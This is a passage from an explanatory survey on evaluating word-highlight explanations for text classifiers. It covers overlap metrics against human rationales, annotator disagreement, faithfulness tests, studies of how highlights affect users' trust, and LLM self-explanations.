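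For a single text, token F1 and IoU can each be calculated from the other, since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. To calculate IoU-F1, DeYoung and colleagues count a highlighted passage as a match if its IoU with a marked passage is above 0.5, then compute F1 from the number of matches. If the words in the example formed one passage, it would not count as a match, because its IoU is exactly 0.50. Dropping one of the two unmarked words would raise the IoU to 3/5, and the passage would then match.

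All of these scores require a cutoff between highlighted and other words. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing one by tracking token precision and recall as the cutoff moves down the whole ranking of words. Suppose the four marked words are at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, and a common estimate of the area is the average, 0.81. If the marked words were at ranks 3, 4, 5 and 8 instead, the average would be 0.48. Both rankings have three marked words in the top five, so token F1 at that cutoff is 0.67 for both.

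Whether to use precision or recall depends on how people marked the texts. If they marked everything relevant and the explanation shows only three words, recall will be low however good those words are, so Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using precision. If people marked only some of the evidence and the explanation shows all of it, recall is fairer.

### How far people agree with each other

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement between HateXplain's annotators was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for marked words, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' marks had an average IoU of only 0.35, equivalent to a token F1 of about 0.52.

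One example is a post that attacks supporters of immigration. Annotators 1 and 3 called it hateful and marked six and five words, respectively. Annotator 2 called it offensive and marked eight, including "idiot", "refugees" and "culture", which the others left out. The IoU of the marked words is 0.83 between annotators 1 and 3, but only 0.56 between 1 and 2 and 0.44 between 2 and 3.

Researchers usually merge such marks by majority vote. Here the vote keeps exactly the six words that annotator 1 marked. Measured against the merged marks, annotator 1 has a token F1 of 1.00, annotator 3 has 0.91 and annotator 2 has 0.71. Annotator 2 made no mistake but read the post differently. An explanation that matched annotator 2's marks perfectly would also get 0.71.

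Annotators agree more on some other tasks. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority and found an average token F1 of 0.80 for film reviews and 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. A classifier's overlap score is hard to interpret without a similar score for human agreement on the same texts.

### Training a classifier to agree

Muscato and colleagues list results for two methods that train BERT on both the labels and the words people marked in HateXplain. The classifiers had almost the same macro-F1 on labels (0.687 and 0.682) and comprehensiveness (0.424 and 0.417), but their IoU-F1 scores were 0.120 and 0.539.

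The first method pushes the attention weights in BERT's last layer towards the words people marked. Mathew and colleagues, who developed it, chose its settings to get the best labels, which may be why its explanations don't match people's marks very well.

The second method is Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, developed. BERT has 144 attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights. SRA picks one of them and adds a penalty to the training objective for hateful and offensive posts:

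$$\text{loss} = \text{labelling loss} + 10 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - r_i)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in the post, $a_i$ is the share of the head's attention on word $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if people marked the word and 0 if they didn't. The penalty is smallest when the head spreads all its attention evenly over the marked words. The explanation then consists of the words that get the most attention from this same head.

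Since both methods train on the marks, a BERT trained only on labels is the better comparison.

| | Labels only | Mathew and colleagues' method | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on labels | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.682 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.411 | 0.651 |
| IoU-F1 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.160 | −0.013 |

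Compared with training on labels only, SRA quadrupled IoU-F1 but raised macro-F1 by 0.008, less than the 0.010 standard deviation between SRA's training runs. So developers can train a classifier to pick more of the same words as people without noticeably improving its labels. Mathew and colleagues' method slightly improved the labels but reduced agreement with people's word choices.

The jump in IoU-F1 also exaggerates the change, since token F1 rose by only about 30%. The IoU threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of 0.67, so a moderate improvement can move many posts past it.

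Eilertsen and colleagues describe SRA's explanations as more faithful. Its sufficiency supports this, since the classifier was slightly more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the whole post. But removing those words lowered its confidence no more than it did for the classifier trained only on labels, so comprehensiveness doesn't support the claim. Most likely, the highlighted words are enough for the label, but the classifier also uses other words. They got similar results whichever head they trained in layers 6 to 11, which suggests that the marks can be used to train a head almost anywhere in the network without much effect on the labels.

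On a Portuguese collection of 7,000 Instagram comments, agreement and comprehensiveness did rise together. Muscato and colleagues compared SRA with a method that trains the network first to guess hidden marks and then to label. Macro-F1 was about 0.90 for both, but SRA had a higher IoU-F1 (0.716 against 0.447) and much higher comprehensiveness (0.454 against 0.158). Training for agreement can therefore produce more faithful explanations, but we can't tell whether it has from the agreement score alone.

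*Why do you think that?* (2020) includes results for an older design, in which one network selects part of the text and a second labels the text from that selection. The table shows what happened when researchers also trained the selecting network on human marks.

| Task | Label F1, without marks | Label F1, with marks | IoU-F1, without marks | IoU-F1, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.000 | 0.218 |
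| Reading comprehension | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.271 |
| Film reviews | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.124 |

Agreement between the words the system selected and those people marked rose on all three tasks, while the labels barely changed. On fact-checking, the original system selected none of the evidence people had marked, yet its labels were just as good.

### Lawyers and a court classifier

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* reports nearly the reverse of the hate speech result. The explanations scored well on faithfulness, but a lawyer found them mostly useless. The classifier was LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts, which predicted from case descriptions whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, with an F1 of 0.77.

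The researchers extracted explanations with two methods:

- MaRC learns a mask over the text. The visible part should preserve the label, hiding that part should undermine it, and the visible part should be short and made up of connected passages.
- ISR scores the words in seven ways, including LIME, attention and random scores, and tries passages of several lengths. For each case, it keeps the combination that changes the classifier's output most when it masks the selected passages.

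Two legal experts then worked on the same ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. The court had found a violation in all ten. Expert A knew this, read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported the finding. Expert B saw only the passages extracted by MaRC, ISR or Expert A, and judged whether each set as a whole supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred.

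| | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of Expert B's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

Higher is better for both normalised scores. Expert B mainly complained that MaRC's passages made no sense. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates and paragraph numbers. Expert A had mostly marked whole paragraphs, which kept the order of events clear. Expert B judged the human selections far more sufficient than MaRC's, though they were shorter in total (3,959 tokens against 5,183).

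With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100% for ISR and from 35% to 93% for MaRC, so the results can't show which method is better. One person gave all the verdicts, and every case involved a violation. The researchers kept the sample small because expert time was expensive. They also tried three open language models, all from 2024 or earlier, as substitutes for Expert B, but their agreement with Expert B was fair at best.

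The faithfulness scores are also less impressive than they look. MaRC directly optimises for what sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure, and ISR selects passages by the effect of masking them. With only MaRC's passages as input, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.58, not far above the 0.51 it got with randomly chosen passages.

It isn't clear whether the fault was in the classifier or the explanations. LEGAL-BERT may rely on dates and paragraph numbers, in which case the fragments revealed a serious problem. Or it may use relevant facts that the extraction methods cut into pieces. In one case, most of ISR's 25 passages were built around paragraph numbers. Removing paragraph numbers from every case and rerunning the classifier would help show whether it relies on them.

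### Do people's marks pass the faithfulness tests?

Carton and colleagues tested human rationales on six datasets with four types of classifier and found that they often didn't score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They should score well on both if they are the right answer for a classifier's explanation. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four classifiers, the comprehensiveness of the human rationales was between 0.3 and 0.5 before normalisation. An explanation that reproduced those rationales exactly would have a token F1 of 1 but the same modest comprehensiveness.

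Sometimes the problem is that the annotator missed relevant words. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply when it was given only the marked words.

In other cases, the classifier is at fault. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In one example, the first sentence said that a man sits on a couch, and the second said that he is lying down. The marks were reasonable, but they had almost no sufficiency, apparently because the classifier hadn't learned that sitting rules out lying down.

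The words people mark still contain a lot of information about the labels. In three of the six datasets, a RoBERTa model trained and tested only on the marked words was more accurate than one trained and tested on the full texts. These words can therefore be good evidence for the label even when a particular classifier didn't rely on them.

The results also depend on the classifier. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, ran the sufficiency test on four small transformers. When given only the same human-marked words, BERT was generally less confident than with the full text, while ModernBERT, a newer relative, was generally more confident.

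### Reading agreement and faithfulness together

Agreement and faithfulness answer different questions, and both answers are necessary before a match or mismatch says much about the classifier.

| | Faithful: the label depended on the highlighted words | Unfaithful: the label depended on something else |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement with people** | On these texts, the classifier used words that people accept as reasons. It may still use a shortcut on other texts. | The explanation looks right but gives no evidence about how the classifier works. A shortcut could be hidden behind it. |
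| **Low agreement with people** | The classifier used words that people didn't mark. They may be a shortcut or good evidence that people left out. | The highlighted words say nothing about the classifier's reasons. Someone should try another explanation method first. |

For a developer looking for shortcuts, the most useful explanations are highly faithful to the classifier but agree little with the words people pick, as with "Posting" and "Host" in the newsgroup classifier. The worst are those that agree closely with people but have low faithfulness.

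Real explanations rarely fit into one cell. For example, SRA's explanations on HateXplain had high agreement and good sufficiency, but no better comprehensiveness than before.

### Why the words may differ

A shortcut is only one of several possible causes of low agreement:

- **Incomplete marks.** People stop once they have marked enough, and the classifier uses other good evidence. Carton and colleagues found a lot of redundant evidence in film reviews and in comments with personal attacks.
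- **Nothing to mark.** A comment is harmless because it contains no attack, so there is no word to point to.
- **Disagreement between people.** A majority vote can discard a reasonable minority's marks. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite a study that found systematic differences between the marks of demographic groups.
- **Different words with the same meaning.** If a person marks "a well-written novel" and the explanation highlights "an engaging book", the overlap is zero.
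- **Different units.** Expert A marked paragraphs and ISR extracted fragments, which would have a low IoU even if every fragment came from the right paragraph.
- **A wrong label.** People marked reasons for the correct label, and the explanation gives reasons for the classifier's label.
- **A task that people don't do by pointing at words.** Software can often identify an author from the frequency of small function words, which few readers would mark.
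- **An unfaithful explanation.** The classifier may have used the marked words even though the explanation method missed them.

Agreement can be similarly misleading, because a classifier can pick some of the same words as people and still give the wrong label. In one hateful post from HateXplain, BERT's explanation included several of the words people had marked, but BERT labelled the post offensive rather than hateful.

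### Agreement as a benchmark

Schlegel and colleagues make a good case for adding human rationales, the words people mark as evidence for a label, to the standard tests for text classifiers. Researchers optimise whatever a benchmark measures, and most benchmarks measure only labels. Schlegel and colleagues argue that producing a good explanation is harder than choosing a label, so a classifier that can do both is more likely to have learned the task. Rationales are also fairly cheap to collect, and software can consistently score their overlap with the words the classifier picks. They acknowledge that overlap measures plausibility (whether an explanation looks reasonable to people) and not faithfulness (whether it reflects how the classifier chose the label), and that it misses similarities in meaning. In the longer term, they want tests of whether explanations help people.

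Their argument works only if the label and the explanation depend on the same evidence. A developer could take the footer classifier and add a separate program trained to highlight the words people usually mark. The combined system could do very well at both predicting labels and matching people's choice of words, but every label would still come from the footer. SRA is less extreme because the trained head is part of the network that produces the label, but the other heads can still use different words.

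Schlegel and colleagues also point to evidence that classifiers trained to explain their labels are more robust. More recent results are mixed. Kamp and colleagues trained their four transformers on six datasets, with and without human marks. The marks sometimes helped with texts on new topics, especially for BERT, but the effect varied with the task and the type of classifier. Marks with better sufficiency did not lead to larger improvements.

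Hate speech provides a more direct test, because a known shortcut is to treat any mention of certain communities as a sign of hate. Mathew and colleagues measured how well a classifier separates toxic posts (hateful or offensive) from normal ones when both mention the same community. They combined the scores for ten communities into one, with most of the weight on the worst. BERT scored 0.762 when trained only on labels and 0.807 with their method, which had the lowest IoU-F1 of the three classifiers. SRA had by far the highest agreement but scored only 0.714. It did best on a related measure, which compares toxic posts that mention a community with normal posts that don't (0.835, against 0.757 and 0.763).

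People marked no words in the normal posts, so an overlap score can't cover those posts. If a classifier flags a harmless post because it mentions a religion, there are no marks to compare its highlighted words with. In hateful posts, a classifier can sometimes match people's marks easily. Three words, all among those people marked most often, appear in 30% of the hateful posts. A classifier that reacted to those words regardless of context would often highlight what people had marked, but it would also flag members of a community who use such words among themselves.

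Averaging can hide a shortcut too. Suppose a classifier's explanations have an average token F1 of 0.65, and it then starts to rely on a footer in 5% of the texts, where the overlap falls to zero. The average drops to about 0.62, which a reader could easily mistake for normal variation between training runs.

Agreement is more useful for choosing which texts to read. A developer could start with the texts with the lowest overlap and check whether deleting the highlighted words changes the label. This works best if the developer hasn't trained the classifier on human marks, because that training can raise overlap without changing what the label depends on.

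## How do highlighted words affect users' trust in a classifier?

A developer can show users the words a classifier highlights and ask whether they approve, which is quicker than collecting human rationales. But users tend to approve most of the highlights, including many for wrong labels.

### What an approval rate measures

Suppose a classifier labels 100 texts and gets 80 right. Users approve the highlighted words for 75 of the right labels and 15 of the wrong ones. They approve 90% of the explanations, but only 83% of the approved labels (75 of 90) are right, slightly more than the 80% the developer could have expected without asking users.

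The rejections are more informative. Half of the ten labels users rejected were wrong, compared with a fifth of all labels. But users rejected few labels, and they missed 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

Very different users could produce the same approval rate:

| Users | Right labels approved (of 80) | Wrong labels approved (of 20) | Approval | Approved labels that are right | Rejected labels that are wrong |
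|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the example | 75 | 15 | 90% | 83% | 50% |
| Those who can't tell right from wrong | 72 | 18 | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Those who reject only wrong labels | 80 | 10 | 90% | 89% | 100% |

If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, and users approve a share $r$ of its right labels and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{a\,r}{a\,r + (1-a)\,w}$$

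When $r$ and $w$ are equal, this is $a$, so approval gives no information about whether a label is right. In the example, $r$ is 0.94 and $w$ is 0.75. If the classifier's accuracy dropped from 80% to 50%, the same users would still approve 84% of its labels, six points fewer than before, but only 56% of the approved labels would be right.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut, like the footer classifier, often gives the right label, so even users who recognise every wrong label could miss the shortcut.

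### How people read the highlights

Users may also misread which words the highlights mark as important. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from online reviews. Red shading of random strength supposedly showed which words a sentiment classifier had used. For each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the classifier.

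Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and were lower for words in long sentences. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what should matter. One worker gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important.

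Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 English speakers and real attribution scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments. Showing the scores as bars instead of coloured backgrounds removed this effect.

These errors hinder anyone looking for a classifier's shortcuts. Punctuation and header fragments such as "Re" are short and have no emotional meaning, so readers will probably underrate them even when the highlights are accurate.

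### Random highlights can raise trust

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers, in groups of 80, to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker judged 20 reviews. Without help, workers were right only 51.1% of the time, compared with 87% for the classifier, a linear support vector machine.

Workers who saw only the classifier's label judged 61.9% of reviews correctly. Workers who also saw the ten most important words highlighted judged 72.5% correctly, and they followed the classifier's label on 78.7% of reviews. When the same number of words were highlighted at random, workers followed the label on 73.4% of reviews, significantly less often than with the real highlights but significantly more often than with no highlights.

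The published averages also show how often people followed wrong labels. With two classes, anyone who overrules a wrong label is right. If people follow a share $T$ of the labels and are right on a share $A$ of the texts, and the classifier's error rate is $e$, then the share of wrong labels they follow is

$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{T-A}{2e}$$

For the real highlights, this gives 0.5 + 0.062/0.26, or about 74%. The same figures imply that people followed about 79% of the right labels. Lai and Tan found no significant difference in trust between right and wrong labels in this group. So people became more accurate mostly because they agreed more often with a classifier that was much more accurate than they were, and they could barely tell when it was wrong.

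A similar calculation helps separate the effect of real highlights from the effect of having any highlights. In every group, people followed right labels more often than wrong ones. Those who saw no highlights were 61.9% accurate, so the share of labels they followed can't have been more than about 66%. Random highlights therefore raised that share by at least seven points, and real ones raised it by about five more.

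Other irrelevant details had a similar effect. People followed the classifier's labels more when they read that it was about 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. This increase largely disappeared when they also read that the classifier was right 5 out of 10 times.

### Random highlights can also lower trust

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, got a different result with offensive tweets. They used classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, the last trained on reversed labels. Each classifier came with four highlighted words per tweet that faithfully reflected its decision, four random highlighted words, or no highlights. Participants labelled 15 tweets on their own, then labelled them again while seeing the classifier's labels.

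The classifier's accuracy affected trust most. At 76% accuracy, random highlights lowered trust but faithful ones didn't. At 97%, both kinds lowered it. Faithful highlights also didn't make people trust the bad classifier.

The task may explain the difference from the hotel reviews. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, and these participants had already decided whether each one was, so a random highlight would often look silly. Few people know which words are typical of a fake hotel review, so almost any highlight could seem like expert knowledge. If this is right, random highlights are most persuasive on tasks where people most need help.

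The tweet experiment was small, though, with 286 valid participants spread over nine conditions, or about 32 in each. Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust partly by whether people changed a correct answer to match a wrong label, and the 97% classifier gave each person only one chance to do that. They also measured trust with a questionnaire, and the two measures didn't match.

Written explanations can have a placebo effect too. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's error was with no written explanation, one for the case they were judging, or one written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the mismatched one, differences that could easily be due to chance. Average confidence, in the same order, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90. Only the real explanations raised confidence significantly, but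 the increase from the mismatched ones was close to significant, and the two did not differ reliably.

Designers can also add persuasive material on purpose. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether three levels of such additions could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful.

### Do highlights help people notice wrong labels?

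We can't fully answer this from the hotel experiment, because the classifier was 87% accurate and agreeing with it was usually right. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) deliberately chose many comments that their classifier got wrong. It was right on only 37.5% of the comments in the study, so people could not do well just by trusting it. The researchers asked 480 crowd workers, 80 per condition, to predict what share of people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three-quarters, or more.

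| What people saw with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with the classifier | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| The classifier's label | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| The label and highlighted words | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| The label and keywords from a simpler classifier | 51.8% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

Seeing the label made people agree with the classifier more. Adding highlights changed neither agreement nor accuracy, but it saved people about two seconds per comment. The highlights in the last row came from a different classifier and didn't necessarily match the label beside them, yet people responded in much the same way.

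Highlights changed which mistakes people made. When people saw highlights without a label, they missed more toxic comments (35.3%, up from 27.6%) and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones (13.3%, down from 17.9%), probably because they paid less attention to the rest of the text. When the label was visible, highlights tended to make people agree less with "toxic" labels and more with "not toxic" ones, which usually came with no highlighted words. People questioned the highlighted words but were less likely to consider what evidence was missing.

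Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied the same issue with language models. Participants judged answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry exam questions, so the results may not carry over to text classification. Each condition had 25 people, who each judged four right answers and four wrong ones. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

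| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and a summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

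Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the reasoning text persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This left a 21-point gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, the same as with arguments for and against. Arguments for and against do look better when accepting a wrong answer is the more serious mistake, but their seven-point improvement over the answer alone could easily be chance, because there were only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per condition.

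False trust also depends on the share of wrong answers in the test. Someone who accepted every answer in this study would have a false trust of 50%. In the example with 100 labels, false trust is 15/90, or 17%, but it would be 44% if the same users judged equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answers. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of cases and the full reasoning text helpful in 56.5%. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they judged 66.7% correctly.

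### Trust that grows without a reason

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed participants a simple classifier that sorted textbook snippets into history and computer science. It displayed the five words that contributed most to each label. The researchers had altered the classifier so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as evidence for history. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 snippets, and the classifier labeled 80% correctly in every round.

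After each round, 144 crowd workers estimated the classifier's accuracy, and their average estimate rose with each round. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 94 students and varied the order of the snippets, in case the later ones had looked easier. The estimates still rose between the first round and the last. The students also rated the highlighted words as more relevant by the end, although the classifier hadn't changed.

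The participants had noticed most of the mistakes, since the researchers excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of either the wrong labels or the right ones. The rise didn't depend on giving feedback, because it also occurred among people who had no reason to think the classifier was learning.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning. This is consistent with the ratings from crowd workers who rated random shading, which also rose gradually over the session. But everyone in the textbook experiments saw highlighted words, so the rise there may have been unrelated to the highlights. In a similar experiment with face detection in photographs, estimates of accuracy fell over time, so more exposure doesn't always raise trust.

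A user who has inspected 45 labels may be more confident than one who has inspected 15, without having better evidence. Developers can check for this by showing each user the texts in a different order and comparing early answers with late ones.

### What users say about highlighted words

Users don't always like highlights. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 online shoppers compare two explanations for each of six product reviews that might be fake. One highlighted words using relevance propagation, and the other was a short explanation written by ChatGPT. Many participants called the highlighting incomplete, unhelpful or misleading, and one asked for a note on why each word was relevant. A few liked the highlighting because it was quick to read.

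People strongly preferred the written accounts on all six scales, including trust and help with decisions. But ChatGPT had labelled all six reviews correctly, so the study couldn't test whether the accounts would also make wrong labels convincing. They probably would, because the researchers asked for explanations that matched how shoppers think about fake reviews, not how the classifier reached its decision. The preference is therefore evidence that people found the accounts plausible, but not that the accounts were faithful to the classifier.

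The correlations between trust, satisfaction and understandability scores were all about 0.95 or higher, so the three sets of questions mostly measured one general impression. More questions of this kind would add little information.

Highlighted words can give users good reason to trust a classifier less. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier text system that users initially thought worked well. Their opinion of it fell when they saw from the highlighted words that it ignored the wider context of the writing.

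### When explanations helped

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), participants guessed how a classifier would label a hotel review, then edited it to make the classifier less confident without changing what the review said about the stay. During practice, they saw highlighted words and watched the classifier's confidence change as they typed. They did not see the highlights in the test rounds.

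With a linear classifier, people who had practised with its word weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 points on the test reviews, compared with 5.9 for those who had practised without them. For BERT, it helped to show people the weights and most important words of a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate it, but neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped. None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses about the label.

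People learned a few of the words that pushed the classifier towards one label or another, but not enough to predict its labels. Knowing a few may still be enough to inspect the classifier, since someone looking for a shortcut only needs to find one. The result also suggests that word lists covering the whole classifier help more than highlights on single texts, at least when users can test their ideas.

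Giving people a reason along with the words has also helped in some cases. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), all eight participants were confused when they saw only the predictive words, and they made up their own explanations, which were often wrong. When a language model suggested a broader pattern behind the words, they became more selective about when to rely on the classifier. However, the suggested patterns were conjectures, so they could also have replaced wrong explanations with more convincing wrong ones.

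*BiasX* (2023) reports an experiment with more than 450 people who moderated toxic posts. Short written explanations of the prejudice implied by a post helped them recognise subtle cases. But explanations that missed the prejudice could be unhelpful or make people's decisions worse.

*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) reports that people became better at detecting fake hotel reviews after a tutorial based on a classifier's explanations, with further explanations available during the test. People learned something useful about the task from the explanations, but this doesn't show that they could judge the classifier.

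### Asking users better questions

To learn something from users' approval of a classifier, a developer should first ask them to label each text and mark the words that support their label, and only then show them the classifier's label and highlights. Carton and colleagues suggest asking for an initial decision because it may make people less biased towards the classifier, although it loses the time that highlights save. The developer can also identify clear cases of misplaced trust, where a user switches from the right label to the classifier's wrong one. The words users marked beforehand can serve as human rationales that the highlights haven't influenced.

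The test needs many labels that the developer knows to be wrong. With 20, an approval rate of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 89%. With 100, the interval narrows to between 66% and 82%. Adding wrong labels makes the overall approval rate unrepresentative, but the developer can put the approval rates for right and wrong labels, along with the classifier's real accuracy, into the formula for $P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved})$.

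Some texts should have random highlights. These should cover as many words as the real highlights, because people tend to prefer explanations that show more evidence. Users shouldn't know which highlights are random. If they approve both kinds about equally often, their approval is not evidence that the real highlights are good. This control takes little extra work because it doesn't require computing more attribution scores.

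It's also better to ask users separate, concrete questions, such as "Is this label right?", "Is this word relevant to the label?" and "Would you rely on this classifier for new texts?", because the answers can differ. The highlighted words in the Steve Martin review were relevant although the label was wrong, and the footer classifier is often right but unreliable. Since users' general impressions tend to influence each answer, developers should ask about relevance word by word and ask about reliance only after users have seen many texts.

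Side-by-side comparisons can reveal differences that single ratings miss. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people trusted a language model's answers about equally regardless of the explanation, but false explanations reduced trust when people ranked several responses together. A developer could show users real and random highlights for the same text and ask which set better supports the label. This only measures which set looks more convincing.

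Finally, approval should appear separately for right and wrong labels. Here are made-up results for the classifier with 80% accuracy, with random highlights added to the earlier example:

| | Real highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Approval when the label is right | 94% | 85% |
| Approval when the label is wrong | 75% | 80% |
| Overall approval | 90% | 84% |
| Approved labels that are right | 83% | 81% |

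A developer who reported only the 90% would make the highlights look very successful, but would leave out that random words would have got 84% and that users would still have approved the real highlights for three-quarters of the wrong labels.

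## Can a language model be asked which words decided its label?

A large language model can label a text and also write a reason for the label, so a developer can ask it for the deciding words instead of computing them. Researchers call the reply a self-explanation. Self-explanations take little computation and often resemble the reasons people give, but in several tests the words in them had less effect on the label than words from an attribution method.

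### Getting a label and a reason from a prompt

To use a language model as a classifier, a developer writes a prompt that describes the task, lists the classes and includes the text to classify. The model continues the prompt with a label, one token at a time. The probabilities it assigns to the possible labels, such as "spam" and "genuine", can serve as its confidence. Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples. Developers can also put labelled examples in the prompt or fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled texts.

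A zero-shot classifier never trained on the labels in a developer's own collection, so it can't have learned from them to rely on a footer. It can still rely on irrelevant associations from its original training.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) compares three kinds of request, which ask the model to list the most important words, rewrite the text with those words blanked out, or edit the text so that its label would change. Other researchers ask the model to score every word or give an explanation in ordinary sentences.

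The order of label and explanation matters. If the model gives the label first, the explanation can't have influenced it and may only be a justification written afterwards. If the model quotes the words first, it generates the label from text that includes them. The quoted words are then more likely to affect the label, but the label may differ from the one the model would have given if it hadn't been asked to explain. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking for explanations can lower accuracy, so developers should measure accuracy with and without the request.

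Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a strict version of the evidence-first order with models that compare summaries. The model first wrote notes with quoted passages, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without being able to change them. This made its rankings and explanations much less sensitive to irrelevant labels attached to the summaries.

### How self-explanations differ from attribution scores

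Attribution methods calculate every score in a defined way. If a language model writes "refund: 0.8", the number isn't a measurement and has no fixed meaning. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked models how they had arrived at their scores. Different models described different procedures, and the answers were largely inconsistent.

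The wording of the request also affects the reasons a model gives. *LEX-EC* (2026) examined language models that judged people's personalities from their writing. With a basic prompt for an explanation, 50.0% of the 226 explanations gave purely linguistic reasons, compared with 67.7% with a prompt that emphasised language. The predictions changed too, though neither prompt was consistently better. Under the basic prompt, sport and fitness came up 14 times in explanations of correct "high" ratings and 14 times for incorrect ones.

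The main advantage of self-explanations is that they take little extra computation, because a language model can give one in the same run as the label. By comparison, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, needed about 440 runs of a language model to estimate the Shapley values for one case with 21 features, even with an efficient method.

### Do the quoted words match human rationales?

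The words a language model quotes to support its label often match the words people mark, at least on short, simple texts. Brandl and Eberle (2024) tested this with Gemma 3 and Qwen3 (both from 2025), Llama 3.1 (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023) in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (earlier titled *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*). When a model labelled a text correctly, they asked it to quote the words that supported the label and compared these with the words people had marked.

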